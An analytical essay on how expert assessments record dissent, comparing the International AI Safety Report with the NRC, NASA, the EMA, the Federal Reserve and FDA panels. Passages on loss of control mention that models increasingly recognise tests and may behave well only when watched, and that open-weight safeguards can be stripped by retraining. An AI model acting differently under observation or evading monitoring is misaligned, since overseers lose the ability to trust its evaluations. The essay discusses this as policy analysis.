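Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations advises him. If he and the secretariat cannot get the panel to agree, he decides. Panel members then see a near-final draft and can ask for their differing views to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

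The rules also require the report to acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. The writers describe those disagreements, usually without naming anyone. Only panel members, not the writers or the senior researchers who advise them, have a right to put their own objections in the report. A specialist who helped draft a passage on loss of control therefore has no right to record a dissent from it, although a government's nominee to the panel does.

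The UK government wrote these procedures for the interim and first full reports, and intended to review them before any later one. Its web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, introduces the second edition and still mentions that the report can note dissenting views, so the option to dissent seems to remain.

A dissenting footnote in a US intelligence estimate rejected the judgment of the Director of Central Intelligence. In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it is less clear whose judgment a dissenter would be rejecting. The report states that its writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that the Chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, but that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or government. Readers therefore can't assume that Bengio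 or anyone else believes a given sentence in it.

Governments have a similarly limited role. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), a short report published between the two full editions, described the panel as providing "technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition repeats the phrase.

### Ireland's two objections

Only the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a section for dissents. This page at the end of the report, headed "Differing views", contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state body that funded research. In the first, Seoighe objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report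 less seriously.

This note identifies the dissenter and gives a reason, which is more than Austria's footnote on nuclear power did in the IPCC's 2007 summary. But it doesn't cite a specific passage or suggest alternative wording. Readers can't tell whether Seoighe thought the risks were smaller than the report implied, or thought the estimates were right but the prose was too gloomy.

Seoighe's second note asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, along with regulation that could reduce the harm. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. He was objecting to the report's scope, not to any judgment in the text.

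Later editions moved partly towards Seoighe's position on tone. The January 2025 edition added that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, although it is unclear whether his note prompted this. On scope, the report moved away from his position. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the earlier treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and left broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments. It does cover manipulation and the effect of AI on critical thinking.

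### What the editions announce

| Edition | Statement of disagreement | Section for dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" | Yes, with two notes |
| January 2025 | The same words, with "we" identified as the contributing experts | No |
| February 2026 | Contributors differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate | No |

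The 2026 wording is more informative because it names the subjects of disagreement. Bengio and colleagues also report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown, and current ways of managing risk are improving but insufficient. However, one contributor could consider safeguards insufficient because they fail too often today, and another because no foreseeable safeguard would control a much more capable system. The statement of convergence doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

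The lack of a dissent section after 2024 is weak evidence that the panel agreed. The UK government (2025) stated that the January 2025 edition followed the agreed procedures, so members presumably could have recorded a differing view. They may have had no objection, or they may have had one and preferred not to sign it. Contributors wrote on that edition's introductory page that they disagreed on some matters.

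### Three disputes in the 2026 edition

The three passages below differ in how much they tell a reader who has to act on the disagreement.

| Part of the record | Loss of control | Jobs | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed judgment | How likely and how severe it is | The size of the effect on wages and employment | Benefits and risks, but no stated dispute |
| Rival positions | Extinction is plausible, or catastrophe is implausible; no odds | Modest effects, or large falls if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | Special requirements or special exemptions, posed as a question |
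| Holders | "Some experts" and "others" | Economists, without names | Missing |
| Reasons | Given for both sides, briefly for the sceptics | Different assumptions about AI's abilities and new kinds of work | Arguments without sides |
| What would settle it | Research gaps, not linked to either side | In part: data on adoption and on new jobs | In part: whether safeguards resist tampering |
| Effect on the decision | A trade-off over access to critical systems | When to act, and how to help workers | Testing before release |

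Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. The two arguments they give for the sceptical view are that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

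Sceptics could use these arguments to reach the same low estimate, yet need to revise it very differently in response to the same evidence. Suppose one sceptic gives AI a 1 percent chance of becoming capable enough, and a 90 percent chance of then defeating the monitoring. Another thinks the capability is 90 percent likely but gives AI only a 1 percent chance of then defeating the monitoring. Both put loss of control at 0.9 percent. If AI systems do become capable enough, the first sceptic's estimate should rise to 90 percent, but the second's should rise only to 1 percent. A policymaker relying on the statement that "others think it implausible" would therefore want to know which argument those sceptics hold.

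The 2026 edition contains evidence against both arguments. The length of task that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, which weakens the first sceptic's argument. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. This weakens the second sceptic's argument, because a model that behaves well only during tests can still pass them. Bengio and colleagues describe both trends but don't connect them to the arguments.

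The International AI Safety Report explains that experts disagree about loss of control because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and where people will deploy it. The interim report gave different reasons for disagreement about a group of risks that included loss of control, hacking and job losses. Its list included how fast capabilities would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well that would work. The newer list covers society's efforts only so far as they affect deployment. This is a loss, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that its concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about how well society would respond.

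The passage on jobs explains its dispute more clearly. Some economists predict modest effects on the whole economy, with little change in total employment. Others argue that if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall significantly. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will do nearly everything more cheaply than people and whether it will create new kinds of work. An economist could hold both views, expecting modest effects from the AI of the next few years and large ones if AI ever outperforms people at nearly all tasks.

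The early data fit this reading. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but other studies found that employment had fallen among young workers in the most exposed occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2 percent in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. These findings cannot refute economists who expect large losses only from much more capable systems. Evidence on what new jobs AI is creating would be more useful, but Bengio and colleagues note that there is little research on this. If new work for people failed to appear as AI spread, the optimists would have to explain why.

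The 2026 edition describes a policy question about open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download, but does not report that experts are divided on it. Researchers with little money can study and adapt such models, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Bengio and colleagues note that this has raised the question of whether some of these models should face stricter requirements or receive exemptions, but they name no one who favours either course.

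These disagreements partly reflect a dispute about method. Some assessors judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If each release raised the risk by 5 percent over the previous level, fifteen releases would more than double it, although no single increase would look alarming. Two assessors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the fifteenth release, because one compares it with the fourteenth and the other with the situation before the first.

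More research could help answer another part of the question. OpenAI reported that its open-weight models did not reach its high capability thresholds even when it deliberately retrained them for harm. Other researchers have shown that people can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. Filtering such examples out of the original training data can work ten times better against this than defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. It is still uncertain how well any of these measures hold up against real attackers. Even so, the passage concludes that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks. This is sensible advice, but it is unexpected in a report that makes no specific policy recommendations, and readers can't tell whether every contributor accepted it.

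The chapter on future capabilities shows how much more detail the report could include. In three sentences, it gives rival forecasts, the type of people who made them and an event that would change some of them. The forecasts are of the chance that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. Forecasters' estimates reached 18 percent assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, although the text doesn't make clear whether this figure is for one group or both.

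### The pace of progress, from 2024 to 2026

In the interim report, some experts considered a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. They disagreed partly about whether developers could keep increasing the resources they put into AI. The 2026 edition largely answers that question. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computing power, data and algorithms could keep improving exponentially until about 2030. They expect neither chip production nor energy to prevent this if investors keep paying.

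By 2026, much of the disagreement had moved to what the resources would achieve. Experts differed on whether AI's gains in mathematics and programming would carry over to other fields, whether ever larger investments would earn enough to continue, and whether AI could greatly speed up research on AI itself. These questions are narrower than those of 2024 and can be tested against later events.

Bengio had already changed his mind on part of this. When OpenAI released test results for its o3 model in December 2024, after writing had ended on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he added a signed note (Bengio, 2025). He wrote that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". The person in charge of an assessment rarely publishes such a note. It identifies someone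 whose view proved wrong and the evidence that changed it, whereas custom discouraged intelligence agencies from pointing out when an old dissent had proved right.

The 2026 edition still describes two camps. Some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to limit progress, while others think progress will accelerate because AI could speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the first, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after about 1960. In the second, it slows. In the third, it continues until AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four "plausible" and report little expert consensus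 on which is most likely.

The scenarios give a planner much more detail than the two phrases of 2024. But the planner can't tell from them, or from the description of the camps, whether anyone still considers a slowdown by far the most likely outcome. Adding the share of contributors who considered each scenario most likely would show how opinion was divided.

### Whose disagreement counts

Saying that "experts disagree" can make unequal positions look equal. The report attributes a view to "some" experts whether a handful of researchers or half the field hold it, and whether the argument for it is careful or careless. Separate ratings for evidence and agreement, like the IPCC's, would at least show readers where the evidence was thin, but the report has no equivalent.

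In his 2024 note on the interim report, Bengio wrote that he expected the next one to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were, given their methods. Weighing studies this way is a better remedy than counting how many experts hold each view, for the reasons Keith gave. The 2026 edition does this in places. For example, it warns that the tasks behind the seven-month doubling don't involve the incomplete information and limited resources of real software work, and so may overstate progress. The report also marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, which alerts readers to a possible conflict of interest.

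The International AI Safety Report gives less of this treatment to sceptics about loss of control. It covers their arguments in one sentence and does not assess how strong they are. The rest of the passage mainly explains how loss of control could happen. Readers have to assemble the sceptical case themselves from facts in the passage, such as that AI agents still failed at longer tasks and that models which misbehaved in experiments usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

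The choice of authors may matter as much as the wording, since the Chair selects the people who decide which disputes to mention. Bengio, the Chair, has warned publicly that AI could escape human control. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own, and the 2026 edition lists this research among the promising ways to keep AI safe. A Chair with other views would probably have produced an at least slightly different report.

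Still, Bengio included sceptics as well as allies. The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did. Sayash Kapoor, who developed that argument with Narayanan, is one of the writers. Government-nominated experts, civil society groups and 18 companies also commented on the draft. This is good evidence that the sceptics were heard, but it doesn't show which sentences Hinton or Narayanan would reject.

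The role of companies raises the same difficulty. Bengio excluded them from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to contribute because they do much of the relevant research. Meta and OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models, reviewed the 2026 draft. The writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate", but their account of the process doesn't mention publishing the comments and replies, which the IPCC does. Readers have no way to check whether either company tried to soften the passage on open-weight models.

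### The missing US nominee

The January 2025 edition listed nominees from 30 countries, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition names 29 of the same countries, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the new edition.

A reader can learn very little about the science from this. The government might have rejected a finding, opposed international work on AI safety in general, or wanted to avoid appearing to support regulation. The 2026 edition records no US objection to any finding. Other governments did not endorse the findings either, since their nominees only gave feedback. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American universities helped write the report, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it.

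The US government's absence matters more for how governments might use the report. Most leading AI models come from the United States, so an assessment that its government does not support is less likely to influence the rules that apply to those models. The government also gave up its way to record a specific objection, because only panel members can request one. If a US nominee had signed a note rejecting the passage on loss of control, other governments could have examined the reasons.

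### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN's *FAQ* dates to a General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025. Its 40 members include Bengio. At a session that Digital Watch Observatory summarised, he said scientific consensus on AI's risks and benefits is hard to reach, and drew parallels with climate science.

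While governments were still negotiating the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a process that included notes of dissenting opinions. Under the proposal, an advisory council could also amend the report's language if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. Because such a vote can overrule a minority, it increases the need to record the minority's views.

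The UN Scientific Panel on AI had published no rule for handling differing views by the time of its preliminary report in July 2026. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus", although its mandate was to document disagreement as well as agreement. They also thought its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she had not opposed it from the start. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to explain how it handles minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each. The preliminary report had noted only that "no member endorses every point", without specifying which points members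 reject or how many members reject them.

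## Dissent that an organisation must answer

Members of the UN panel can reject points in its report without anyone having to reply. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, an employee who objects to a decision can require managers to answer in writing. An employee who objects, whether at the NRC or at an AI company, is in a weaker position than an intelligence chief who signs a footnote, because the employee works for the people whose judgment is in dispute, while the chief runs a separate agency.

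### Objecting before the NRC issues a document

An NRC document normally circulates among the staff responsible for it, who sign to show that they concur. Under the NRC's (2020) rules for its non-concurrence process, anyone listed to sign can refuse and file an objection. The document's author, contributors and reviewers can also file one. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors can't use the process. The objector must normally try to settle the matter informally first.

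On the form, the employee gives their reasons, the possible effect on the NRC's mission, and alternatives, and says whether they want a written evaluation. If they don't, managers must read the objection and sign the form, but don't have to explain their decision. If they do, a coordinator first agrees a summary of the issues with them, so that both sides are discussing the same objection. The coordinator then writes an evaluation detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. The senior manager above the person who will sign the document approves the evaluation.

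These rules make it harder to outmanoeuvre a dissenter by changing the text late, which Carlin complained that drafters of intelligence estimates did. Everyone who has already concurred receives the objection and the reply, and can withdraw their concurrence. If managers change the document, the employee should see the new version before the form records whether they still object. Except in rare circumstances, nobody may sign the document until the process is complete, and managers may not blame the employee for the delay.

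The objection can still leave little trace. An employee who doesn't want a dispute can ask to come off the list of signatories, which removes their name from the document. If an employee files a non-concurrence and later drops it, the NRC keeps the form for internal use and removes any mention of the objection from the document. Even when the employee persists, the manager who signs the document can leave the objection out of the text.

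Papers for the commissioners who head the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are an exception, because staff must attach the form recording a non-concurrence. In one paper on changes to reactor inspections, staff also mentioned a non-concurrence in the text and identified the part of the proposal it concerned, so the commissioners knew what was disputed before they voted.

### Challenging a position the NRC has already taken

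Once the NRC has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, even if they had no part in the original decision. The NRC (2023) requires the filer to summarise the existing position, explain how their own differs, propose alternatives, and assess what will happen if the agency doesn't change its position. This gives readers most of what they need to act on a disagreement, but the filer doesn't have to say what evidence would change their mind.

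A panel, normally of three specialists, reviews the filing. The filer can suggest members, and the panel should normally include one of those suggested. The chair must not be the filer's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and the panel should, as far as possible, exclude people who helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer, investigates, and reports its conclusions.

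The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing, so the first decision usually falls to someone with a stake in the outcome. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The official who made the first decision submits a statement of views, and the decision on appeal is final.

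The filer can ask the NRC to make the case file public, but managers decide whether to release it and what to remove. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous filings under this procedure, but someone who fears exposure can file through a manager who keeps their name from the other participants. A freedom of information request might still reveal the name. The NRC bans reprisals, and staff can complain to its inspector general, who investigates independently, or take a safety concern to Congress. Filers must still carry out work based on a decision they think is wrong.

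### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

In 2008 a geophysicist discovered the Shoreline fault near Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric. The company sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a reassessment of the local geology in 2011. Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the plant, argued in the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion* on the case that three local faults could shake the plant significantly harder than the earthquake used to set its safe-shutdown standard.

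NRC staff saw no breach of the licence. According to a petition summarised in the Federal Register's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017), they treated the new information as a "lesser-included case" within the larger Hosgri earthquake, which the plant could already withstand. Peck replied that the licence set a different standard. He wanted PG&E to obtain a licence amendment and keep the plant closed until then.

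According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck argued that running a plant outside the conditions it was designed for erodes its safety margins. He did not report an immediate safety problem. Both sides could therefore have agreed on how hard the ground would shake and still disagreed about whether the plant could run. Seismologists were studying the site at the time under the SSHAC process, but no branch of a logic tree could have represented Peck's objection, because it concerned the licence rather than the geology.

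Peck used both of the NRC's procedures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, an article by an advocacy group that sided with Peck. New Times, a local newspaper, dates the differing professional opinion to 19 July 2013. Internal NRC emails show that the panel finished its report in May 2014. Peck lost and appealed. While the appeal was pending, the environmental group Friends of the Earth obtained and published the filing. On 10 September 2014, almost fourteen months after Peck filed, the NRC announced that it had rejected the appeal and released a case file that an NRC index lists at 164 pages.

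New Times' *SOLID GROUND* summarises the panel's findings. The panel saw no significant immediate concern about earthquakes and concluded that staff had followed the appropriate processes, but it accepted that Peck had drawn attention to ambiguities in the licence. It also found that the NRC had no formal guidance for evaluating new information on natural hazards, which had led people to interpret the requirements differently. It expected the framework for judging the new information to come from a seismic report that PG&E owed the NRC after the Fukushima accident.

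Peck told the newspaper that the reviewers "didn't address the issues". The NRC had replied to his point about methods by saying that there was more than one appropriate way to evaluate the new information, the Santa Barbara Independent reported. That explains why the staff's method was acceptable, but not why the licence didn't require Peck's. An organisation that has to reply to dissent can write a long and careful document and still leave the dissenter's main question unanswered.

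PG&E published its own study within an hour of the NRC's announcement. The study raised the estimated magnitude of the largest earthquake expected on the Hosgri fault from 7.1 to 7.3, and on the Shoreline fault from 6.5 to 6.76. Both new estimates were below the 7.5 that the plant could reportedly withstand. The figures supported the judgment that the plant was safe, but they could not show what its licence required.

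The filing did not close the plant. Friends of the Earth pursued the matter through its petition, and the NRC published a notice on it in 2017. In 2022 California extended the plant's operation through 2030 and required PG&E to update its earthquake assessment. The state's Independent Peer Review Panel (2026) found that parts of the update needed clarification and more documentation, and it was still exchanging comments with PG&E in February 2026. The panel's reviewers can read Peck's argument and the NRC's answer in full, which they could not do if Peck had only complained to a supervisor.

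### NASA's formal dissent

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers decided not to obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email objecting strongly to that decision but never sent it.

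The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It found that barriers inside the organisation had stifled professional differences of opinion. Managers had also reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required evidence that it was safe. The engineers could not show that it was unsafe without the images they had asked for.

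NASA later gave engineering, safety and medical specialists a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule. Under its rules for space flight projects, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent is a substantive disagreement that the person considers important enough for higher management to review promptly.

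At NASA, the two sides write a joint document if there is time. They set out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an urgent case, they can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. The manager's decision is sent to the dissenter and kept in the project's records. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator.

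Writing the document jointly is a good way to find out where a disagreement lies, because neither side can misstate the other's position without being challenged. It would have suited the Columbia dispute, which was about what the lack of evidence meant. But the procedure starts only when someone raises a dissent, so it would not have helped an engineer who was unwilling to send an objection.

In June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching until NASA had redesigned part of the foam on the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July. One safe flight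 can't show who was right about a risk that everyone thought was fairly small, but the record made clear that Griffin had accepted the risk of losing a shuttle rather than its crew.

### Published divergence at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Most members of its committee on human medicines come from national regulators. A 2004 EU regulation requires the committee to try to reach a scientific consensus. If it fails, its opinion must contain the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The EMA publishes these positions with its assessment of the medicine, and the members who disagree sign their statement.

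Mysimba, a weight-loss drug, shows why the grounds for dissent matter. In December 2014 a majority of the committee recommended approval. A minority that included the French member disagreed, partly because of doubts about the drug's long-term safety for the heart. In 2025 the committee completed another review and again found that the benefits outweighed the risks. However, it concluded that evidence on heart safety beyond a year of use was still inadequate, and it tightened the advice on when to stop treatment. The dissenters had identified a gap in the evidence, without showing that the drug was harmful. That gap was still open a decade later, and doctors could have read about it from the start.

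The EMA doesn't require the majority to answer each dissenting argument. Its assessment gives the majority's reasons, but readers may have to work out which of those reasons answer the objection.

### How the procedures compare

| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | EMA divergent position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the NRC issues a document | After the NRC has taken a position | When a team member disputes a decision or action | When the committee adopts its opinion |
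| Duty to reply | Written evaluation if the employee asks for one | Panel report and written decision, with an appeal for employees | Written decision from higher management, with appeals | None beyond the majority's own reasons |
| Protection | Ban on reprisals; no blame for delay | Ban on reprisals; filing through a manager possible | Ban on retribution | No separate complaints route in the rule on divergent positions |
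| Publication | If managers agree | If managers agree | In the project's records, not automatically public | With the EMA's assessment |

An objection is easier to accept before a decision than after it. When Peck's differing professional opinion reached the panel, agreeing with it would have meant telling the public that a running plant was breaching its licence. A reviewer who objects to a draft asks managers only to change a document that nobody outside the agency has relied on. But new evidence often appears after a decision, and an organisation that allowed objections only to drafts would have no formal way to receive it.

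None of these bodies combines a duty to answer the dissenter with automatic publication. The EMA can publish names with relatively little risk to dissenters because most committee members work for national regulators, which may share their view. NRC engineers who dissent have to keep working for the managers whose judgment they disputed. Compulsory publication would give outsiders a fuller record but might deter some engineers from filing. As a compromise, the NRC lets filers ask for their names to be removed from a public file, although colleagues could often guess who they are.

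### Do staff use and trust them?

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and that staff use the two procedures about ten times or fewer. This could mean that informal discussion resolves nearly every disagreement or that people are afraid to file, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. If 1 percent of 3,000 decisions a year left a specialist with a serious objection, ten filings would cover a third of the thirty objections.

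The NRC's own reviews give some reason to doubt the reassuring explanation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expected of the process and explain it clearly to staff. In June 2018 the NRC completed a study of reprisal and the "chilling effect", which it later used to revise both sets of rules. The agency uses "chilling effect" to mean a reasonable perception that managers suppress or discourage differing views or will punish people for them. An organisation can have this problem even if nobody has suffered a reprisal, so a low number of proven complaints would be weak evidence of trust.

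A more useful measure would compare people who filed with colleagues who had a serious objection but stayed silent. The rules already let the NRC's programme office ask the inspector general for the number of reprisal allegations staff have made and the number that investigators have substantiated. But those figures leave out people who never filed. Their reasons for not filing matter most, and only a confidential survey could collect them.

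Slow answers may also discourage people. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for a non-concurrence from a historical 59 business days to between 11 and 15, and its target for a differing professional opinion from 135 to between 11 and 21. King said that the agency had often been slow and that many of the issues had little significance for safety. Two trials of the new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. Staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else until it is finished, which is a sensible way to save time without shortening the review.

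The new targets are still very tight for a difficult case. Under the 2023 rules, a panel had 75 business days to write its report and the office director had 30 to decide. The whole process is now supposed to take less time than the director had for the decision alone. A panel could check a calculation in 21 days, but it would struggle to work through a licensing history like Diablo Canyon's.

The NRC will also rank each objection by its safety significance at the start and put more resources into those that rank higher. This is reasonable when the dissenter and the managers agree on how significant the objection is, but often they don't. Peck's filing identified no immediate safety problem, so it might have ranked low in an early screening, yet the panel that investigated it found gaps in the agency's guidance.

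The changes come from a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, and a presidential order to reform the NRC. The law required the agency to keep any delay from a differing opinion proportionate to the opinion's significance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports reform, had also held a workshop that June where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve the procedures.

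The same presidential order has led to 27 sets of proposed or completed rule changes, so NRC staff have more to object to while there is less time to answer their objections. On 18 September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the agency, wrote to its chairman asking for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the reforms, with management's response to each, within 15 days (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask for these specific files because the NRC's rules require it to keep them, even when the published decision doesn't mention any objection.

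## How recorded dissent affects experts and readers

An NRC engineer who knows that Congress may ask for the file might prepare an objection more thoroughly, or might decide not to submit it. Economists have measured both reactions at the US Federal Reserve, where policymakers learned in 1993 that the public would be able to read what they said in private meetings.

### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

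The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its members are seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional reserve banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and most members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

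*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares what members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. It covers the 19 members in office at the time, with 920 observations, one for each member at each meeting. It separates the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the discussion of policy, in which they react to the chairman's proposal. After the change, the meetings were more like a series of prepared speeches. In the policy discussion, members spoke 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers, but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions.

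Other things changed in the 1990s too, so the researchers also compared newcomers with veterans. Someone with little reputation has more to gain or lose from what outsiders think, so publicity should affect newcomers more. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers raised a wider range of topics and increased their use of numbers more than colleagues with 20 years' more experience did. The difference in the use of numbers was about half the earlier average. In the policy discussion, the number of statements newcomers made fell relative to veterans by 34 percent of the earlier average, and the number of questions by 52 percent. Newcomers also kept closer to the topics their colleagues were discussing.

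The evidence that newcomers hid their disagreements is weaker. The researchers used the topics each member raised to predict whether that member would agree with Greenspan. On this measure, newcomers became 3.5 percent more likely to agree relative to veterans, while the committee as a whole showed no significant change. When the researchers instead used an earlier study's record of spoken dissents, compiled by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

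Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, because the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what others, including Greenspan, discussed later. That measures influence on the discussion, so it can't show that the committee set better interest rates.

A risk assessment that records dissent exposes much less than a transcript, which contains every half-formed idea and naive question with the speaker's name. It records a position that someone has chosen to defend. Experts should therefore hold back fewer questions if an organisation keeps the discussion private and publishes only the final positions and reasons. Most of the benefit of publishing transcripts might remain, since experts who must defend a position in print still have a reason to prepare.

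The committee's formal votes, which are public, are less encouraging. According to Calomiris (2020), governors dissented 208 times from 1957 to 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. The rate fell from about 5.5 a year to one every five years. Dissents by the regional presidents fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Both groups faced the same publicity, so it can't explain the difference alone. Calomiris suggests that members settle embarrassing disagreements by negotiating outside the meeting. Governors have more opportunity to do this because they work in the same buildings as the chairman. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

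The missing dissents also skewed the record. Only 28 percent of governors' dissents had favoured tighter policy, compared with 78 percent of the presidents'. Anyone relying on the votes after 1993 would probably have concluded that nearly all the disagreement came from people who wanted higher interest rates.

### Drug panels that vote at the same moment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, panel members announced their votes and reasons one after another. Since then, they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes only after the count. The paper *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared the two systems using 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016.

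| | Voting in turn | Voting at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| New drugs that panels recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
| Recommended and approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later needed one | 33% (14 of 43) | 9% (6 of 68) |

A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety label. The panels recommended slightly more drugs, so these results did not come from rejecting more of them. After allowing for differences in the products and the panels' membership, the researchers estimated a smaller fall in unanimity, from 45 to 32 percent.

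The safety results need more caution. Drugs approved later had less time to show problems. An analysis that allowed for this still found significantly fewer new boxed warnings, but the fall in withdrawals, which are rare, was not statistically significant. Every panel changed its voting system on the same date, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during those years.

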